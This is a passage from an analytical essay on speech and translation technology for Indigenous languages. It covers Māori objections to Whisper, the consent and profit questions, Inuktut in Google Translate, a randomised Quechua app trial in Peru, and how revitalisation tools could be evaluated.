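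Speakers also have to decide which spelling the system should use. Nheengatu has at least four spelling traditions, and the constitution spells some words in two ways. Carraro and colleagues leave the choice to the community. A company that adds such a language has to make the same choice, whether or not it consults the community.

### Te Hiku Media's case against Whisper

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues wrote the best-known attack on these systems, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), for Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's language technology programme. Te Hiku was building its own models, and Keoni Mahelona had told a conference the year before that it did so because big technology companies didn't yet care. In the slides for that talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona also advised communities not to store their data on "free" platforms such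 as YouTube and Facebook.

OpenAI then released Whisper, a speech recogniser that could transcribe Māori. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian. The Māori audio is only 0.2% of the total, but it is more than four times what Te Hiku's contest collected. The Māori figure may not be exact, since large collections often mislabel languages. When Meta had speakers check recordings in 206 languages, they found mislabelled recordings in 20 of them.

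In the essay, Mahelona and colleagues mainly ask where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from that data and release it. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted these questions on his blog, and the Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reprints longer passages. In those passages, Mahelona and colleagues say that OpenAI's paper doesn't name its sources and that one can infer it took the recordings from the web. That inference is reasonable given OpenAI's own description, but it doesn't establish whose voices OpenAI used or what those speakers had agreed to.

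The team also tried Whisper, and they write that they were excited by the chance to adapt it into a bilingual recogniser for Māori and English. According to a summary on the website Best of AI, they trained it further on recordings that Te Hiku looks after. The adapted version made far fewer errors and added punctuation, but they said they wouldn't use such a model in their products. Te Hiku's rule is to use only data that people have given with proper permission, and Whisper's usefulness doesn't change how OpenAI got its training data.

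Mahelona and colleagues give several reasons for calling this colonisation. Outsiders once tried to make the Māori language extinct and now decide what happens to it. The results create more opportunities for companies and non-Indigenous people than for Māori. An authoritarian government could adapt Whisper to listen in on Indigenous groups. They conclude that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori, and Hawaiians should decide whether Duolingo teaches Hawaiian.

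The comparison to taking land has limits, because the holder of a recording still has it after someone copies it. The comparison fits better if it means that OpenAI took away Māori people's power to decide how their recordings are used, because they can no longer set conditions for a model once a company has trained and released it.

The essay's complaints about quality, consent and profit need different remedies, and a company could fully resolve one without addressing the other two.

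### Poor quality

Flawed tests may be one reason companies overrate their own systems. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues from the Te Hiku team marked the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test, as if a student had written it. Translators had translated its sentences from Wikipedia text. One sentence described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Long vowels had the wrong marks, and many sentences followed English grammar. Māori people came up only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

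Only four people read the sentences aloud, two of them with poor pronunciation, and they sometimes misread the text, so a recogniser that wrote down exactly what they said would be scored as making errors. On this test, Whisper large-v3 gets 36.5% of Māori words wrong, according to ElevenLabs, which sells a competing product. Te Hiku's 10% comes from its own test, so the two figures aren't comparable.

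Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930, whose way of speaking the community most wants to hear again. As the station's recogniser got better at recognising their speech, its FLEURS score got worse. A company that judged the same changes to the recogniser by FLEURS would have rejected them. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Hiku's test has its own bias towards the Far North, but a tribal station there has good reason to accept it.

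Errors can also spread into the language. Duncan and colleagues warn that anyone can copy the faulty sentences from a public dataset. Machine translation could do this on a much larger scale. If a language has 1,000 web pages by fluent writers and an enthusiast uses a translator to add 1,000 more to its Wikipedia, half of the web text available to train the next model in that language will be machine-made. In English, 1,000 bad pages would make no difference. Learning materials carry a similar risk. Meta's translation system already learns partly from about 135 million machine-translated sentences, though its engineers chose that method deliberately and tested the results.

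This argument concerns what could happen and doesn't show how much damage machine-made text has done. Fluent speakers would have to check samples of pages in many small languages to measure that damage. In the meantime, a site can limit the risk by labelling machine translations and asking a fluent speaker to approve them before publication.

Poor quality is the complaint that better models can fix. Meta's systems already make far fewer errors than they did in 2022, so the pages people produce with them should contain fewer mistakes. But someone has to be able to judge whether the output is better. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that global companies accept a lower standard of Māori pronunciation and that no proficient speakers help create their tools. Google has since worked with the Māori Language Commission on place names, which suggests that companies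 can correct this when they choose to.

### Lack of consent

Improving Whisper's accuracy would not change how it was trained. To address the complaint about consent, a company has to ask before it trains a model, or remove the data and train again. A user called mmitchell proposed the second remedy on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The user's post, *Māori language governance & removal*, asked OpenAI to consult Māori on how it could use their data and to release new versions without the language. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version.

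When people have not consented, better models can make some of the consequences worse. An accurate speech recogniser is a much better surveillance tool than one that gets every third word wrong. Keren and colleagues mention this danger, along with unwanted moderation of what people say online. Accuracy also helps the community's own archive, so the danger is a reason to give people a say, and perhaps less of a reason to hope that the technology stays bad.

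Meta's paid recordings weaken the excuse that asking permission is impossible at such a scale. The company aimed for ten speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages and worked through local organisations that recruited and paid them. But those speakers can consent only for themselves, and Meta released the recordings openly, so a community that objects later can't withdraw them. The recogniser also learned from an internal collection of publicly available speech, and Keren and colleagues describe no such agreements for that collection. They concede that payment doesn't solve every problem, since some people may feel financial pressure to take part.

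Not all Māori accept that a company needs permission to work with the language itself. Karaitiana Taiuru, writing about a dispute between Te Hiku and an international company, argues that the Māori language doesn't belong to any person or tribe, or to Māori as a whole. Taiuru wants everyone to use the language everywhere and denies that anyone can colonise it. This is a good objection to a veto over software that speaks Māori. It is a weaker objection to a veto over particular recordings, because someone can welcome every new speaker of the language and still refuse to hand over a recorded interview with their grandmother.

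*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Indigenous technology and culture experts thought large multilingual systems could help revive their languages, but feared that companies would distort their cultures and deprive people of their rights by collecting data without consent.

### Inuktut in Google Translate

Inuit in Canada had a better experience with a large company. In October 2024, Google Translate added Inuktut, which about 40,000 people in Canada speak. It was the service's first Indigenous language from Canada. Google thanked first-language speakers and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), the national Inuit organisation, for their advice.

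The idea of adding Inuktut to Google Translate came from Google. Isaac Caswell, a Google engineer, says in Nunatsiaq News' *Google Translate adds Inuktut language to its online service* that he and a few colleagues began the wider project in 2020, when the service had no Indigenous languages from the Americas. McIntyre (2024), in *Google Translate adds Inuktut as first Indigenous language in Canada*, reports that Inuktut qualified because there was enough text online to train the model. The service handles both the Latin alphabet and syllabics, the script many Inuit use.

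ITK linked to Canadian Press' *Inuktut becomes first Indigenous language in Canada to be on Google Translate* (2024) on its website. That suggests it was pleased with the result, though it doesn't prove that every Inuit writer agreed to the use of their text. The welcome also fits what Kuhn's team had heard, that the Inuit were the only group in Canada with much interest in translation. Google's approach might have been much less welcome in a community that wanted help with teaching.

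In Nunatsiaq News' *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’* (2024), professional translators Suzie Napayok and Jeannie Nayoumealuk tried the service and found it helpful for simple text but not for complicated work. It translated having one's hands tied, in the legal sense, as having them tied with a rope. Inuit were consulted about this service, which still made serious mistakes, while Te Hiku was offered a useful tool without being consulted.

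### Profit that goes elsewhere

Mahelona and colleagues want any profit from the language to go to Māori, and write that "only Māori should be selling Māori language as a service". Taken literally, this would stop a non-Māori publisher from selling a textbook, even if the book's author were Māori and wanted the publisher to sell it. A narrower demand, that people who supply the data should share in what a company earns from it, is easier to defend.

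If OpenAI earned $10 million from Whisper and divided it equally among all the hours of speech used to train it, the 1,381 hours of Māori would bring in only about $20,000. Other benefits could be worth more, such as free transcription for Māori schools and broadcasters, or wages for the specialists who check the output. Keren and colleagues report that Meta's community partners similarly want large companies that use language data to put money back into creating and looking after it.

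Free release meets part of this demand. OpenAI and Meta both let other people download their speech recognisers, so a Māori company can build on them without paying for a licence. A much richer company abroad can do the same, and it can afford more computers and a sales team. Health workers in Nigeria already use Meta's recogniser to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, a benefit that doesn't depend on who owns the model. But the people who recorded the Hausa used to train it were paid only if Meta or its partners had hired them.

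Better models don't correct this imbalance and could increase it. Taiuru expects licensed interpreters and native speakers to lose the most from automatic translation, whoever builds it. Napayok and Nayoumealuk each run a translation business, and a service that handles simple text well could take their easiest paid work and, as it improves, some of the harder work too. Inuit readers would gain from having more to read in Inuktut, but the translators would need another way to earn a living from the language.

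## Whether technology helps people keep using a language

Better translation software gives people more to read in their language, but parents may still speak a different one to their children. People who build language technology often assume that having more to read will lead parents to speak the language to their children, as the organisers of the 2019 Paris conference did. In 2017, at an Australian meeting on digital tools for Indigenous languages, a 23-year-old Anaiwan man named Callum Clayton-Dixon told the audience that "you don't revive a language with an app". In his view, people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and with their country. According to Bird, the audience applauded, but neither side had much evidence for its view.

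### Was Bird's complaint fair?

In his 2020 paper, Bird wrote that speech and language technologists "do not systematically evaluate" the claim that their work improves a language's chances of survival. The reasoning behind the claim, as he describes it, is a chain:

1. Software helps linguists record and transcribe a language.
2. Linguists and teachers turn the transcripts into dictionaries and lessons.
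3. Learners use these materials.
4. More people speak the language.

Engineers usually build a prototype for the first link, measure its error rate and stop there. Bird also saw "scant evidence after 25 years" that recording endangered languages, with or without new software, had done much to save them.

The complaint was fair, and it applies to more than software. Lewis and Simons (2017), in *Sustaining Language Use*, draw on some 80 years of fieldwork at SIL International, a Christian organisation that works on lesser-known languages. They concede that the effectiveness of efforts to promote local languages is "yet to be fully understood". Näslund-Hadley, Hernández-Agramonte and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research in *Mobile-assisted indigenous language learning* and found many apps for Indigenous languages but no study that had measured an app's causal effect on learning.

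Success stories don't fill this gap, because companies tend to choose languages that are already doing relatively well. In 2018 Time reported that Duolingo had picked Hawaiian and Navajo partly because both had large, passionate communities already teaching the language to a new generation. If the number of speakers later rises, the cause may be that teaching rather than the app.

### A randomised trial in Peru

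Näslund-Hadley and colleagues then ran a trial of their own, which is the best evidence since Bird's paper. They tested an app for Quechua Collao, a variety from southern Peru, like this:

1. They selected 202 schools in Cusco and Puno. Each had electricity and enough tablets, and was either in a town or within 30 minutes of a provincial capital. Only about a fifth of the students spoke Quechua as their first language.
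2. A lottery gave the programme to 102 schools. The other 100 carried on as before.
3. From August to November 2024, students aged roughly 11 to 14 used the app in class. They listened to Quechua sentences, matched them with Spanish ones, put words in order and recorded themselves.
4. Students took Quechua tests and answered a questionnaire before and after the programme. The final sample was 4,464 students in 200 schools.

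The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the students' results were spread.

| What the researchers measured | Effect | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|
| General Quechua test | 0.137 | Yes |
| Test of what the app taught | 0.330 | Yes |
| Reported use in public places | 0.187 | Yes |
| Reported use with people outside the family | 0.176 | Yes |
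| Reported use with family members | 0.066 | No |
| Reported use at home | 0.012 | No |
| Stated attitudes to Quechua | 0.037 | No |

A gain of 0.137 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can a Language App Boost Indigenous Language Skills?*, a summary from an organisation that helped run the study, reports gains of four percentage points on the general test and eight on the app's content. These gains are respectable, since the effect per hour implies that students spent only about 13 hours on the programme on average.

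It is less clear that the app produced these results. Many teachers' Quechua was too weak for them to lead the lessons, so specialist trainers led most of the sessions in 91% of the class groups. The other schools got no app, trainer or lesson guides. Thirteen hours with a good trainer and a printed workbook might have worked just as well, and Näslund-Hadley and colleagues accept that they can't separate these effects. The Inter-American Development Bank, which employs two of the four researchers, also helped create the app. The lottery limits how far that could bias the results, but an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

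The results on language use need even more caution. The "public places" included school, and the "people outside the family" included teachers and classmates, so a student who spoke Quechua only in the new lessons could truthfully report speaking it more in public and with people outside the family. The students also reported their own behaviour, just after a programme that had encouraged them to speak Quechua. The summary mentions more use with close family members, but that result is no longer clear once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

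Use of Quechua at home, where parents pass on a language, did not change. Three months of lessons for 12-year-olds were unlikely to change it. It is too early to know whether any of these students will speak Quechua to their own children in 15 years.

### Learning a language and using it

Apps can teach a language. In *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation*, González-Fernández and de la Viña (2025) followed 337 Spanish speakers who learned English for 16 weeks, with Duolingo or in a classroom. Both groups made significant progress. The Duolingo learners did better on general proficiency and on recognising words, while the classroom learners improved more in listening.

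But someone who learns English from an app will find it everywhere, whereas someone who learns a small language from one may have nobody to talk to after the lesson. School programmes face the same problem. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology about his research on Gaelic in Scotland, Stuart Dunmore says most participants reported using little Gaelic with friends, siblings or partners. He finds it hard to avoid the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman's conclusion that school programmes fail in the long run if people don't normally use the language outside the classroom.

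A fair test would also compare an app with other ways to spend the money, such as immersion schooling, in which teachers use the Indigenous language for ordinary lessons. UCLA's *ILI Study Research Brief* (2026) reports steady growth in speaking, grammar, vocabulary and listening among immersion students in the United States. Children in immersion schools use the language every school day, but these results also concern learning, not what the children speak at home.

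### What works, for whom and why

Wiltshire, Bird and Hardwick (2022), in *Understanding how language revitalisation works*, reviewed 125 publications on revitalisation, with a focus on Australia. They suspected that, apart from a handful of successes, programmes may not be achieving what people want. They identified 13 initial theories of how programmes are supposed to work, and two major gaps: how a programme strengthens a community, and how it keeps people committed. The synthesis covers revitalisation in general and doesn't measure the effect of technology. It does suggest why a tool that works technically might still fail. An accurate dictionary app, for example, doesn't give people a reason to keep coming to class.

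Their method comes from realist evaluation. A trial measures a programme's average effect, while a realist evaluator asks what the programme offered, how people responded and which circumstances made them respond that way. The evaluator starts with a theory, tests it against what happened and revises it.

For example, a first theory about the Kunwinjku syllable app might be that its suggestions encourage people to practise writing by reducing their fear of misspelling. An evaluator would test this by looking for people who can already spell confidently. If they use the app just as eagerly, fear of misspelling is probably not the explanation, and the topic of the recordings may matter more.

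This approach suits small communities because evaluators can learn from a few people. But an inventive evaluator can find a theory to fit almost any result. Writing down beforehand what would count against the theory helps, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. According to Aikuma's research page *Steven Bird*, Bird is now working on a project to build an evidence base on Aboriginal language programmes and how they work in each place.

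### Levels of sustainable use and the FAMED conditions

Before anyone can measure whether a tool helps, they have to decide what it should help people achieve. Lewis and Simons start with knowledge. A community asks which knowledge it needs to pass on, such as its history or its ways of farming, and then which of its languages should carry that knowledge. They rate languages on a 13-level scale, on which they consider only four levels sustainable:

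| Level | What people do with the language |
|---|---|
| Sustainable literacy | They use it vigorously and write it, with lasting support from schools |
| Sustainable orality | All generations speak it face to face |
| Sustainable identity | They value it as part of their heritage, but nobody speaks it beyond a symbolic level |
| Sustainable history | Nobody needs to speak it, because a safe archive holds good records |

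A tool can succeed at one level and fail at another. A well-kept archive, for example, preserves a language's history even if no one learns to speak the language from it. The scale also treats spoken use with little writing as a stable state.

For a language to stay at any of these levels, they think five conditions must hold, which they abbreviate as FAMED:

1. Functions: people have things to do in the language.
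2. Acquisition: they have a way to learn it well enough to do those things.
3. Motivation: they expect to gain something from learning it.
4. Environment: the policies of governments and other organisations favour it.
5. Differentiation: people share habits about when to use this language and when to use the dominant one.

Bird expects differentiation to be the hardest for technology to achieve. If an app only lets people do what they already do in English, they can easily go back to using English.

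The Peruvian programme clearly improved acquisition. The environment was already fairly favourable, since Quechua is an official language and the state runs bilingual schools. Attitudes, the closest measure of motivation, did not change. Differentiation is harder to judge. People in Peru mostly speak Quechua with family and Spanish in public, and the programme raised reported use of Quechua in public. That could mean Quechua is gaining new functions, or the increase could end when the lessons do.

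The five conditions are a good checklist, but Lewis and Simons drew them from experience and present the model as unfinished. A tool that meets all five could plausibly succeed, but meeting them doesn't show that it has succeeded.

### Measures that a community chooses

Communities may want outcomes that language tests and speaker counts don't measure. Wiltshire's doctoral thesis, *You gotta feel good first before you can start learning language* (2024), describes work with Miriwoong language workers in Kununurra, Western Australia. Standard realist interviews didn't produce useful explanations, so Wiltshire switched to yarning, an Indigenous research method based on exchanging stories. The workers said that people have to feel good before they can learn, meaning that they need confidence, pride and connection to the community. On this view, a programme that embarrasses learners has neglected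 what they need first, even if it raises their test scores.

Some evidence links language with wellbeing. Whalen, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization*, reviewed 130 publications and classed 62% of the reported effects as positive, 17% as neutral and 21% as negative. Effects were positive far more often in qualitative studies (25 of 26) than in quantitative ones (65 of 119). Whalen and colleagues expected self-reports to lean towards the positive. Much of the quantitative evidence is correlational, so people who speak their language may be healthier because they live near family or on their own land. The review doesn't show that an app would improve anyone's health, and a tally of effects can't support its conclusion that language programmes are cost-effective.

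Bird suggests asking simpler questions about a project as a whole. How much of the money went to Indigenous participants? Which products did community members receive, and can they maintain them? What do the participants think of the project? A council could answer these within a year. The answers would show whether the project was fair and useful, though a fair project may still have no effect on how often people speak the language.

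Community measures have drawbacks. If each project sets its own goals, a funder can't easily compare projects, though they could share one or two measures and choose the rest themselves. A team under pressure may also choose goals that it knows it will meet. Agreeing on the goals before the work begins reduces this problem.

### Two invented recognisers

Suppose a community of 600 speakers has two speech recognisers. Recogniser A takes dictation with a word error rate of 12%, but nobody uses it because people write their messages in English. Recogniser B has a word error rate of 30%. The local archive has used it to transcribe old interviews, and about 40 families search the transcripts every week for relatives, places and stories.

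Recogniser A is far more accurate, but searching requires less accuracy than dictation. If B gets each word right with a probability of 0.7 and its errors are random, the chance that it catches at least one of $k$ mentions of a place is

$$1 - 0.3^k.$$

The chance that a search finds a name is 70% if the name is mentioned once and 97% if it is mentioned three times. For A, the figures would be 88% and 99.8%. Real recognisers do worse on rare names, and their errors cluster where a speaker mumbles. But once a family finds the right interview, they can listen to the recording and ignore the transcript.

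We can also score both on the five conditions, giving 0 for no support, 1 for some and 2 for strong support:

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 12% | 30% |
| Functions | 0: nobody dictates in the language | 2: families search and listen every week |
| Acquisition | 0: nobody learns from it | 1: learners hear fluent speech but don't practise speaking |
| Motivation | 0: English already does the job | 2: the voices belong to their relatives |
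| Environment | 1: a grant paid for it | 1: the archive maintains it |
| Differentiation | 0: it copies English dictation | 2: people go to these stories for the language itself |
| Total out of 10 | 1 | 8 |

B is clearly the better tool for this community, but the total is only a rough guide, because the scores are judgements and a high score on one condition can't make up for a zero on another. B's weak point is acquisition. If families listen to the interviews and then discuss them in English, B helps sustain the community's identity and history but not everyday speech. The regular searchers may also be the families who already spoke the language most.

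Accuracy still matters once people have a use for the tool. If the archive could run A on its interviews instead, families would find 88% of the places a speaker mentions only once, up from 70%.

### An audit for speech recognition

In August 2026 Jay Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test that could have warned the builders of recogniser A. The test, published in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, covers three harms. "Misrecognition" means the system gets the words or the speaker's request wrong, or refuses the language altogether. "Misalignment" means the words look right but the meaning has changed. Hindi, for example, has a respectful "you", *aap*, and a familiar one, *tum*, and a system may treat them as the same. "Mistrust" means people stop using a system because it seems unreliable, disrespectful or likely to spy on them.

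A minimum audit has five steps:

1. Researchers define where people will use the system, who they are and how serious a mistake would be.
2. They build a test set with ordinary requests, specialist words, idioms, polite forms, mixed languages and cases in which the system should refuse. They report how many speakers, utterances and minutes it contains.
3. They appoint fluent community members for each variety of the language, an engineer and, where mistakes could be dangerous, a local expert in the subject.
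4. The evaluators label each failure by type, so that a wrong word doesn't count as the same thing as a lost sign of respect.
5. Community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons and decide what needs repair.

For Yoruba, the evaluators would check tones as well as spelling, because a change of tone can turn one word into another. The community may also decide that the system should not recognise certain speech, for reasons of privacy or cultural protocol.

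The audit is a clear improvement on the error rate alone. Because it records how many people abandon a system, it would quickly reveal the problem with recogniser A. But nobody has yet tested whether different evaluators would reach the same results. The audit also measures how well a system treats its users, not whether they keep using the language, so a clinic's recogniser could pass every step while families speak less and less of the language at home.

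### The shortage of evaluators

Audits like this depend on people who know both the language and the culture well. Marivate argued in May 2026 that there are too few of them, and that engineers can add languages to a model much faster than anyone can find people qualified to check the results. Marivate calls this the "Annotation Scarcity Paradox". Chatbots have made the shortage worse, because a literate speaker can mark a transcript right or wrong, but someone checking a chatbot's health advice must also judge whether it is accurate, safe and suitably polite.

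Marivate estimates that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some speech recognition, while a major set of language tests covers 64. This shows that testing lags behind development. Marivate doesn't count the evaluators, and he draws mainly on African examples and his own experience.

The proposed remedies all have limits. A language model can grade another model's answers, but its grades are likely to be unreliable in a language that barely appears in its training data. Large volunteer projects reach more people, but volunteers tire, and those with good internet connections tend to be overrepresented. Item response theory estimates which test questions best separate good systems from bad ones. If every system passes the same 900 of 1,000 questions, a specialist can concentrate on the other 100. But someone must first mark enough answers to identify them, which is hardest for the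 smallest languages.

Paying evaluators properly and training more of them would help. But an elder who spends a day marking a chatbot's sentences can't spend that day talking with children. If the evaluation takes more of speakers' time than the tool saves, the community may be better off without either.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether a tool keeps a language in use, researchers would have to measure how much people speak it, with and without the tool, over several years. A strong study might go like this:

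1. Forty communities, each with its own language, ask for the same kind of tool, such as a searchable archive.
2. Families keep diaries or make short recordings, which they control, so that researchers can estimate how often adults and children speak the language together. Each community adds a measure of its own.
3. A lottery gives 20 communities the tool immediately. The other 20 get it three years later, and in the meantime receive the same amount of money for something else they choose, such as a teacher's wages.
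4. Researchers repeat the measurements every year and interview people to learn why the tool worked in some places and not in others.

This would show whether the tool helps more than other uses of the money, which is what a funder needs to know. A third group that received neither the tool nor the other spending would show whether the tool helps at all, but few communities would volunteer for it. Even three years is short, because the real test is whether today's children will speak the language to their own children.

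Most small languages couldn't support such a trial alone. Imagine a language with four schools, two of which get an app. There are only six ways to choose two schools out of four, so even if an app did nothing, the two schools that got it would come out on top one time in six. The margin of error would also be enormous. The Peruvian researchers estimated the effect on the general test with a standard error of 0.029. If everything else stayed the same, four schools instead of 200 would give

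$$0.029 \times \sqrt{\frac{200}{4}} \approx 0.21,$$

or a margin of about 0.4 in either direction, roughly three times the effect they found.

Control groups in small communities are also hard to keep separate. Cousins at different schools share phones, and a family without the archive can visit one that has it. A comparison group from elsewhere would involve another language, with different schools, a different history and a different number of elders. Where the remaining speakers are old, a council can reasonably refuse a lottery for access that might make it wait three years.

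A single community can still learn something about an archive's effect by comparing how often families speak the language before and after they get access. It could record this for six months before the archive opens and for a year afterwards, giving different households access on randomly chosen dates. If families repeatedly speak the language more soon after getting access, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. The results would be harder to interpret if households shared the archive with neighbours who did not yet have access, and they would provide little evidence about other languages, but the community would learn more about its own tool than it could from an error rate.
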